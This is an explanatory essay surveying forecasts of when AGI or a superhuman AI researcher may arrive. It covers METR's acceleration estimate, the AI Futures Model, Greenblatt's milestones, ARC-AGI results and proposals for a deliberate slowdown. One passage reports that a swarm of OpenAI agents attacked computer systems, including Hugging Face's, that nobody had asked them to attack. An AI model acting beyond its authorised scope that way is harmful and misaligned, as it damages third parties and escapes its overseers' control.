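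Nobody has measured that number in a company where AI does all the research, because no such company exists. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows what will happen to progress when there is far more AI talent than computing power. He thought it could fizzle out completely or "go vertical". METR has since reported no sign of bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, which is evidence against an early fizzle. TheZvi notes, though, that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

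Training also takes time. A better algorithm only improves an AI that does research once the company has trained a new model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely but did not rule them out.

Sceptics often add that every exponential trend eventually flattens. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, replies that a trend needn't flatten at the moment someone is studying it. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's measurements and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released broke from their predicted path. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that progress will level off by 2028, but it doesn't rule out specific reasons to expect a slowdown. Alexander names one, a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028.

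### From AI research to other work

An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still be a poor lawyer or financial controller. The forecasters expect this gap to close quickly because a company could put a huge number of these AIs to work on it. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to being far better than the best humans at every cognitive task in about a year.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is compatible with the forecast of TED-AI (AI that can automate all white-collar work), because the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and employers could take much longer to use it. Alexander gives only a 25%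 chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within three years of becoming able to do 90% of it.

A more damaging objection is that AI researchers may lack the information they need. Much of what a good lawyer or manager knows comes from years of working on cases and with colleagues, and little of it is written down. A company might have to put its AI into many workplaces before the AI could learn the jobs done there, however clever the company's researchers were. The forecasters can reply that better research should produce AI that learns from much less experience. This may be right, but nobody has shown it, and METR's measurements cover only one AI company's work on AI.

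### Six ways to estimate when AI will outdo human researchers

Lifland and colleagues used six methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. Several of the methods depend on how much AI is already speeding up progress. METR estimated that progress had sped up about twofold in total and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of that. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland's team used. The team reckons that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

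| Method | Main input | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of labour uplift | How much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The changing share of research and development tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
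| Uplift per point of a capability index | How much more each additional point now adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | An assumed feedback loop in AI software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method is a simplified version of the full AI Futures Model. It extrapolates the current pace in a straight line, so it doesn't depend on any further speedup from the feedback loop. The result shifts between July and September depending on whether the team allows for uncertainty in the model's other settings.

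For labour uplift, the team extrapolated the growth in workers' self-reported productivity gains. This method gives the latest date of the six. It omits any extra speed-up from automation, which would make the date earlier, but workers may be exaggerating their gains, in which case the date should be later.

The automation method uses a graph from Anthropic that sorts the company's research and development tasks by how much of each AI can do. The team extrapolated the recent shift towards higher levels of automation until it reached SAR. They again ignored any further acceleration, so the estimate could be too late if the loop is working. It could also be too early, because the last few tasks might be much harder to automate than the earlier ones.

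The fourth method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Each additional point on the index now multiplies uplift by more than it used to, and Lifland and colleagues assumed that this multiplier would keep rising in a straight line. If the staff's reports are accurate, the method gives a date of December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the whole speed-up must have happened since then, so the trend is steeper and the date moves up to July 2027.

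Davidson's model produces superintelligence in about a year, so an SAR would have to come in 2027 to meet the end-of-2028 deadline. But the model assumes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. That assumption is the fourth step of the argument, so the model's result can't be evidence for that step.

The last method runs the full AI Futures Model many times, with the same range of settings as before, and keeps only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median run reaches SAR in February 2027. The date is so early partly because AI already has a median researcher's taste in September 2026 in the typical remaining run. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 makes the date later, because it rules out many of the runs with the steepest growth.

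### One calculation by hand

Kokotajlo's August calculation for the earlier milestone, an Automated Coder (AC), can be redone with the new evidence. As a formula, it is:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

By the rule above, a 1.7-fold acceleration implies a current productivity uplift of 4. Kokotajlo's August figures give a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The part that AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1, would then have to grow from 3 to 19. That takes about 2.7 doublings, or 13 months, so counting from the start of November 2026, AC would arrive in December 2027.

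Halving the doubling time brings that forward to May 2027, and doubling it pushes the date back to January 2029. The current uplift matters about as much:

| Current uplift | Doubling every 2.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's August estimate) | September 2027 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| 4 (derived from the acceleration) | May 2027 | December 2027 | January 2029 |
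| 12 (reported by staff) | End of 2026 | February 2027 | June 2027 |

The required uplift matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value the team used in its full model in August, adds three and a half months to the middle estimate.

These dates are rough, and reasonable inputs can give an AC date that is almost immediate or more than three years away. The uplift of 4 covers research work as a whole, and the gain in coding alone is probably larger, so the middle row may be slightly too late. The table also assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time could shorten as automation spreads or lengthen as the remaining tasks get harder. SAR would come some time after AC.

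### The forecasters' doubts about their own models

Lifland and colleagues warned that they might have made modelling errors because they were hurrying to publish, but they thought it very unlikely that these would undermine their main conclusions.

The bigger problem is that their August model had given the acceleration less than a 4% chance. They examined several explanations, including that the model's settings or structure were wrong, but the analysis was preliminary and they reached no firm conclusion.

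*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the current model, gave later dates than the old model, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. METR's report suggests that this change was a mistake.

The miss weakens the filtered model in particular. With the most aggressive settings, the filter throws away more than 96% of the simulations. The surviving runs may be good guides if only the model's settings were wrong, but if its structure is wrong, they may have matched November's figure by luck and may be of little use as forecasts. This method will face a test soon, since February 2027 is less than three months away.

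The agreement among these six methods is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent, because they overlap a great deal. The research taste method is a simplified form of the full model, and both depend on the acceleration at Anthropic. The labour uplift method and one version of the ECI method use the same reports from staff. An error in METR's estimate, or exaggeration by Anthropic's employees, would therefore affect several of the dates.

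Other modellers have reached later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a February research note, criticised the AI Futures Model for relying too heavily on time horizons. Changing one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The note recommended more direct measures such as uplift, which the team adopted in August. The 2032 forecast predates METR's study of Anthropic, so it doesn't account for the recent acceleration.

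### Todd's case from continuing trends

Todd's argument relies much less on the feedback loop. Better models earn more money, which pays for more computing power, which makes still better models. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year.

In spring 2026, Todd thought that existing trends, if they continued, would probably lead to "something like AGI" in three to four years, so roughly 2029 or 2030. An acceleration could shorten that to one or two years, or roughly 2027 or 2028. Even on Todd's optimistic view, then, AGI by the end of 2028 requires progress to speed up.

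At the time, he thought it was too early to tell whether it had. Anthropic might simply have been catching up with OpenAI, or it might have made Mythos unusually large. He named several signs to watch for, and the results since then have been mixed:

- He wanted to see whether Mythos could complete six-hour tasks with 80% success. METR's result for the preview was only about half that.
- He suspected that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the progress. METR later said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
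- He asked whether Anthropic's rapid revenue growth would last. By November, Patel and Christiano were discussing why revenue growth was slowing when AI progress had supposedly doubled.

The METR report is the strongest evidence for an acceleration, because it used internal data that Todd didn't have. The slower revenue growth is a reason for some caution, though a shortage of computing power to serve customers could also hold back revenue while research speeds up.

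### Christiano and Patel

Christiano went further than Todd in November, telling Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development continues without a slowdown, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Superintelligence would count as AGI, so his chance of AGI by the end of 2028 should be higher than one in three under the same condition.

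He had changed his mind because of two developments in the previous two months, AI's success at research in mathematics and computer science and the publication of METR's report. He thought automated research could compress ten years of AI progress into one. He also said his most obvious past mistake as a forecaster had been expecting slower progress than occurred.

He doesn't claim much precision. In his Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that any probability of an AI takeover was a subjective opinion, because there was no quantitative model or comparable set of past events to base it on. The same caution applies to his one in three estimate for superintelligence, which also depends on something that has never happened.

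Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the arrival date dramatically. Even so, unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) had arrived by the end of 2028.

Patel's dates are a little later than Christiano's. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that in October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI was "a couple years away" from matching humans across all cognitive domains. That would be about the end of 2028. In a later essay, he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. The two predictions are compatible because matching the best experts is harder.

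Patel also told Cowen about a conversation with someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, or by about July 2027. Patel asked whether this was because of a new model or a test result, and the person said they couldn't talk about it.

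## The case that it will take longer than a year or two

Many people who expect AGI fairly soon still think one or two years is too early. Their view requires only that some of the work will take longer than the shortest forecasts allow, even if progress continues. Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed case of this kind in a November 2025 Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance, although he thought such systems were more likely than not within ten years.

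### Working backwards from March 2027

Greenblatt's tests for powerful AI can't settle the question until mid-2027, so he also worked out what people should see earlier if Anthropic was right. He took the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches roughly that level in September 2027. He estimated that real AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI in June 2025, 27 months before it reaches that level. Anthropic's date left only 17 months, so he compressed the scenario's remaining events into about 60% of the time.

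| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks, and is extremely reliable on easy half-hour ones |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
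| December 2026 | – | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Meets the tests for powerful AI |

A speed-up of 3 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers do all their work, including meetings, three times as fast.

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower than this. He predicted that in December 2026 engineers would be working 1.75 times as fast and AI could usually complete tasks that take nearly a day, which is roughly what the table has for March.

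### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

His main reason was that existing trends pointed to much later dates. If the trend in METR's measurements continued, AI at the end of 2026 would be able to complete 16-hour software tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. He guessed that in real engineering work at an AI company, the tasks it could complete at those rates would be about half as long, which is far short of automating the whole job.

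He also thought that long time horizons would not be enough to automate engineering. METR compares AI with competent engineers, but a company can't automate its engineering until AI beats its best engineers at their hardest tasks. AI has often taken more than a year to get from one level to the other. Engineers also probably have many skills that they seldom need and that are hard to train into AI. Getting from automated engineering to powerful AI might then take another one to four years.

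So meeting Anthropic's date probably required a breakthrough big enough to break the trend, and Greenblatt thought these happened about once a decade in AI. At that rate, the chance of one in the 16 months from November 2025 to March 2027 is about 12%. Not every such breakthrough would be big enough or early enough to meet the date, so Greenblatt's figure of about 6% is reasonable, although he didn't derive it this way.

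One of several objections he considered was that AI would speed up its own development long before it could do all the engineering. He replied that even if engineers became ten times as fast, AI progress might be only 70% faster, because many other things also limit it. Another objection was that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. That might be true eventually, but for Anthropic to be right, almost all of the effect had to appear within the next two doublings.

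He had more sympathy with people who extrapolated from the past 18 months. AI could barely work on software by itself at the start of that period and was decent at it by the end, so another 18 months might be enough to get it the rest of the way. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

### The milestones in December 2026

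The best data for checking the task milestones comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. In March they completed 13% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so AI missed that month's milestone at OpenAI by a wide margin. The speed-up may have been closer to the target. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, but people tend to overestimate such gains.

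By June, estimates of the speed-up had diverged. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the Mythos preview sped up their work fourfold, which was above the milestone, while Greenblatt put the speed-up at about 1.6 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

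The June tasks are easier to judge. One of Greenblatt's examples was writing efficient software to run a large model on an unfamiliar chip. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code for systems that run and serve models. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Greenblatt's half-hour tasks were easier to check than the ones in Naam's estimate, so the comparison isn't exact, but AI seems to have missed this milestone too.

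The September milestone required AI to complete most tasks that would take an engineer many months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. Greenblatt had also said that by September AI should be able to do the job of a junior research engineer with a little management. OpenAI came closer to this. It announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026)). In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

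AI will almost certainly miss the December milestone. OpenAI says people are still central to its research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

One part of Greenblatt's timeline did happen early. The timeline had AI building huge, easily checked programs from scratch, such as a new version of a compiler, in October or November 2026, but Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself by the spring.

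### Greenblatt's own forecast

Greenblatt's forecast was also imperfect. He expected a model to reach 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% on METR's tests at the end of 2026, but the Mythos preview reached both in May. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that the 16-hour result was only for 50% success, but the three-hour result at 80% also came more than half a year early.

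Greenblatt was further off on the pace of research. METR estimated in November that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. By his rule of thumb, progress speeds up that much when engineers are ten times as fast, which is double his September milestone. METR's estimate could be too high, AI could be speeding up other research work besides engineering, or the rule could be wrong. In any case, he had expected a much smaller speedup. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought that automation might start to speed up research substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% success, which he put four years away.

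On OpenAI's everyday work, by contrast, progress was slower than he predicted. An agent that completes 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks does not yet complete most tasks that take nearly a day. On the company's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own figure is 14 points a year since late 2024 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)). That is only 17% faster, far less than the doubling at Anthropic, though the two indexes aren't identical.

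Greenblatt was probably right that powerful AI would not arrive by early 2027. That outcome would be only weak evidence that 6% was a better estimate than 20%, because someone who said 20% would also have expected it.

### What he has said since

In April 2026 Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives his reasons. Several new models in a row had been better than he expected, and he had greatly underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check. He had thought it could handle such tasks when they were about four times as long as the ones in METR's tests, but the true figure seemed to be about 20 times and could be well over 100. On these tasks, AI can write its own tests and keep correcting the program until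 it passes them.

He still found the models' judgment poor. When he set his system of agents to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily, it made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments, because it was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

Greenblatt's median date for "AI R&D parity" was early 2031. Parity means that a leading company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later.

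These dates predate METR's November report. In his original essay, Greenblatt said that if progress in 2026 fell between his forecast and Anthropic's timeline, he should move his dates earlier and Anthropic should move its later. But he also said that even if AI met every milestone up to June, he would give powerful AI only a 25% chance of arriving by mid-2028.

### Five conditions at 80%

A more general argument for later dates is that many things have to go right. The case for AGI by the end of 2028 has five steps, from automated coding to general ability. Suppose each has an 80% chance of happening in time. If they are independent, the chance of all five is:

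0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

So someone who thinks every step is likely should still think AGI by then is slightly unlikely.

The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent. The same facts about AI, such as how well current training methods work, affect all five. Suppose those methods are equally likely to be powerful or limited, and each step has a 95% chance if they are powerful and a 65% chance if they are limited. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) ÷ 2, or about 44%. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%.

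If AI R&D parity came as early as mid-2028, Greenblatt would expect a shorter wait from then until TED-AI, because parity that early would mean AI was advancing quickly.

The result also depends heavily on the probability given to each step. If the five steps are independent, 90% for each gives 59%, and 70% gives 17%. A sceptic can also lower the result by dividing the route into ten steps and still giving each one 80%, which yields 11%. Splitting an 80% step into two equally likely steps should raise each to about 89%, but this is easy to forget. If a second, independent route to AGI also had a 33% chance, the total would rise to 55%.

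The argument is still a useful check on anyone who concludes that a whole scenario is plausible because each step is. But it can show that a date is too early only if someone defends the probability assigned to each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

### Abilities that are still missing

In April 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind listed several abilities that models still lack, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Models don't automatically learn from new experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they still make basic errors of reasoning. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave the difficulty of learning on the job as a central reason for doubting short timelines. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought problems like these would take about a decade to solve.

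A new employee who forgot everything each evening would never become good at most jobs, however clever they were. An AI with the same problem could pass professional exams and still be unable to replace the professionals.

But listing what AI still lacks doesn't show how long it will take to develop. Hassabis himself expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and Patel has since moved his forecast for AI that matches the best experts in every field to about 2030. Companies can also work around a model's weak memory by giving it extensive notes about a project, though this is clumsier than learning and may not be enough for jobs that depend on knowledge nobody has written down.

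Reliability matters because errors add up. If an AI does each step of a task correctly 95% of the time, it will get through 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. But if it caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate over the 20 steps would rise to about 90%. Greenblatt thinks this kind of recovery explains why AI does so well on software it can test. Recovery helps much less when a mistake is hard to see or undo.

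AI systems also lack research taste, at least in part. OpenAI's agents still struggle with judgment and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Greenblatt thinks taste in many fields comes mostly from pretraining, which he estimates is improving two or three times more slowly than AI overall.

There are early signs that this gap is closing too. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, Infobae reports. Another idea came from a researcher but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few anecdotes about one model, but they make it risky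 to assume that an ability missing today will still be missing in two years.

### Chips, power and time to run experiments

AI companies need chips, data centres and electricity, which take time to supply however good the software is. Anyone who expects AGI in 2027 has to assume that companies can build it largely with facilities that already exist or are under construction.

For now, though, the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI data listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* In April, Greenblatt expected this growth to start slowing within about three years because of limits on chip production or investment, and he already saw signs of a memory chip shortage.

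A slowdown in computing growth in about 2029 would do little to prevent AGI by the end of 2028. In the reasoning *METR Time Horizons* describes, progress will slow too if the industry hasn't reached AGI by the time computing growth slows, and many years of smaller improvements may follow. Limits on computing power are therefore a good reason to take much later dates seriously, but a weaker reason to rule out early ones.

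Experiments are a more immediate limit. As AI takes over the quick parts of research, the slow parts account for more of the remaining time. If AI makes four-fifths of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that four-fifths instantly, the researcher would be five times as fast.

OpenAI's staff seem to find computing power harder to give up than colleagues. When they were asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

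AI also uses expensive experiments less well than people do. METR tested this in summer 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though this figure is very uncertain, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to find improvements. AI gave better value for money than people only on budgets below a break-even point, which METR put between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A frontier company's important experiments cost far more. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, did achieve real improvements of 1% and 1.5%, and stronger models have come out since.

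The main evidence on the other side is that METR found no such limits at Anthropic, but that finding covers only the next 12 months. METR also changed its view several times during the study and was not confident in its final conclusion (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

### The odds for any single year

Researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, and people have often thought human-level AI was near. That record makes the chance of it arriving in any particular year look low. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet from the number of times it could have. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives about a 1% chance for the next year and 3% for the next two.

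But the answer depends on what counts as an opportunity. If we count units of computing power instead of years, and capacity has always doubled every seven months, the next two years will bring almost ten times as much computing as all of history so far. The same rule then gives AGI a 91% chance of arriving within two years. Neither this estimate nor the one based on calendar years deserves much trust. Counting years ignores the enormous growth in effort, and counting computing power is only right if nothing else matters.

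Greenblatt's rate for major breakthroughs is more useful because they have happened several times. At one a decade, the chance of one between December 2026 and the end of 2028 is about 19%. That is a reasonable starting point for people who think current trends will fall short of AGI by then. It is too low for anyone who thinks AI is already speeding up research enough to make breakthroughs unnecessary or more frequent.

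### A deliberate slowdown

AGI could also arrive later because people decide to delay it. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

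Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei was asking for a slowdown, not a halt. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make AI safer. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both publicly agreed with him.

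A delay of that length would be enough to change whether AGI arrives within the next two years. If AI would otherwise automate all white-collar work at the end of 2027, an extra year or two moves the date to the end of 2028 or 2029. The forecasters with the shortest timelines, including Lifland and colleagues in their November forecast, assume no such delay. Someone can therefore accept all their technical arguments and still expect a later date.

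So far the companies have done much less than this. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, while it improved security and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Its researchers also moved towards safety work, on which recorded effort grew 77% between January and September. But OpenAI is still working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September Anthropic committed only to the first step, giving evaluators access, which doesn't slow anything by itself. METR studied the company from August to the end of October, so its estimate that progress had doubled covers the weeks just after Amodei's essay.

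Even after a real slowdown, progress might still be fast. If Anthropic halved its pace, it would only return to its pace before October 2025. A milestone that was 12 months away would then be 24 months away, still within two years. An agreement to slow down would also have to cover rivals, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. He has since published a second essay on what AI legislation should include, which Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197*.

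### Mowshowitz: under 50%, but not far under

Mowshowitz accepts much of the evidence for very short timelines but doesn't treat them as the default. In November he wrote on his blog, thezvi, that the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was below 50%, "but not so far under". He also thought it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no significant chance.

He disagrees with Lifland and colleagues less than the headlines suggest. They think SAR is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, while he thinks it's a little less likely than not. He thinks many things could affect how fast AI progresses and how much it needs to improve before it can take over research, and he considers the measurements so far noisy.

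Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens that year. In *AI #194*, he told readers to prepare both for the world to "go crazy" in 2027 and for things to still look mostly normal in 2029. If 2027 is uneventful, he thinks people who gave superintelligence a real chance that year should lose some credibility, but only about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others thought Clinton was 99% certain to win.

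## The case that current methods fall short, and the case that a date is the wrong question

Greenblatt and Mowshowitz doubt the earliest dates but accept that today's methods could lead to AGI. Two other groups object to more than the dates. Some researchers think that large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next word, lack something essential, so more training alone will never make them AGI. Others expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and institutions will determine how fast its effects appear.

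The two views are easy to confuse because both imply that the next few years will be less dramatic than *AI 2027* suggests. But much better LLMs would be strong evidence against the view that LLMs are a dead end, and hardly any evidence against the view that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who argue that adoption is slow, told readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that if disappointment with GPT-5 had nudged them towards their view, they had possibly misunderstood it.

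### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks language turned out to be the easy part. He argued in October in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, while most information about the physical world is not.

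LeCun wants to build "world models" instead. A video of a busy street could continue in countless ways, so a system that tried to predict every detail would mostly fail. His design learns a simplified description of the scene and predicts how that description will change. A machine with such a model could predict the result of an action before deciding whether to take it. He described this kind of planning in an April lecture at Brown University (2026), where he also dismissed the idea that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence.

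His main evidence is that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, even though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice. In July he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He acknowledged to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that they are useful for other things. He also has money at stake, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models.

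Some of LeCun's more specific predictions have failed. In 2022 he said that no LLM, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. He also argued that an LLM's errors would multiply as it wrote, until long answers went wrong. The strong form of that argument proved wrong when the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 worked on software for hours and corrected their own mistakes. His claims about robots and cars still hold. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers, but only within areas the company has chosen.

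How much this matters for the date of AGI depends on the definition. LeCun's argument is a strong reason to doubt an early date for the ESPAI milestone, which includes physical work, and for the Metaculus question with the model car. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an early date under LEAP's definition, which leaves physical work out. His concession about code and mathematics also supports the case for an earlier date, because much of AI research is code and mathematics, so LLMs might help find the missing ingredient. In 2024 LeCun expected his own route to human-level AI to take at least a decade, but capable AI assistants could shorten that.

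LeCun's central claim would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, a robot controlled mainly by an LLM could do unfamiliar housework in homes it had never seen. AI that could do most desk jobs would refute only part of his case.

### Chollet's tests of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this standard, an AI that has practised on millions of similar problems may be highly skilled without being very intelligent. The first two versions of his test are visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The third, launched in March 2026, puts an AI agent into small games without telling it the rules or the goal.

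In 2024 Chollet called LLMs a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years because other approaches were losing out on funding. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeated the argument in October 2026 and added that no LLM had come close to the mark on ARC-AGI. The claim about ARC-AGI was already out of date. The main results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Japanese technology site ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

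| Test | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, December 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's adapter, September 2026 | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best competition entry, December 2026 | 72.56% |

With the adapter, Astra solved 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median person who completed them, and its average number of moves was 51.7% lower than people's. That is direct evidence about efficient learning, the ability Chollet thought LLMs lacked. At least in small, closed worlds, an LLM can now explore something unfamiliar, work out the rules and plan. The result also weakens LeCun's claim that LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions, though he could fairly reply that a game with fixed rules is as predictable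 as code.

The results don't refute Chollet completely. The adapter preserves Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the standard software lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The 37-point difference suggests that Astra can understand most of the games but easily loses track of its reasoning, which is the memory problem that Hassabis also describes. The competition entries made progress by reasoning symbolically and adapting during the test, so they are not simply larger LLMs. Astra's 62.7% run also cost $26,000, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* counts cost as part of efficiency.

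ARC Prize says that saturating the third test would not prove AGI, because its environments are closed and limited. This is reasonable, but it means the test can only show that AGI is absent. The next test with a new format will be a better check. If a general-purpose LLM matched people on it from the day of release, with standard software and at a similar cost, that would largely refute the claim that LLMs can't learn new things efficiently.

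### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. He objects to METR's 16-hour result out of the same concern, because it allows a 50% failure rate, which few employers would accept from a person.

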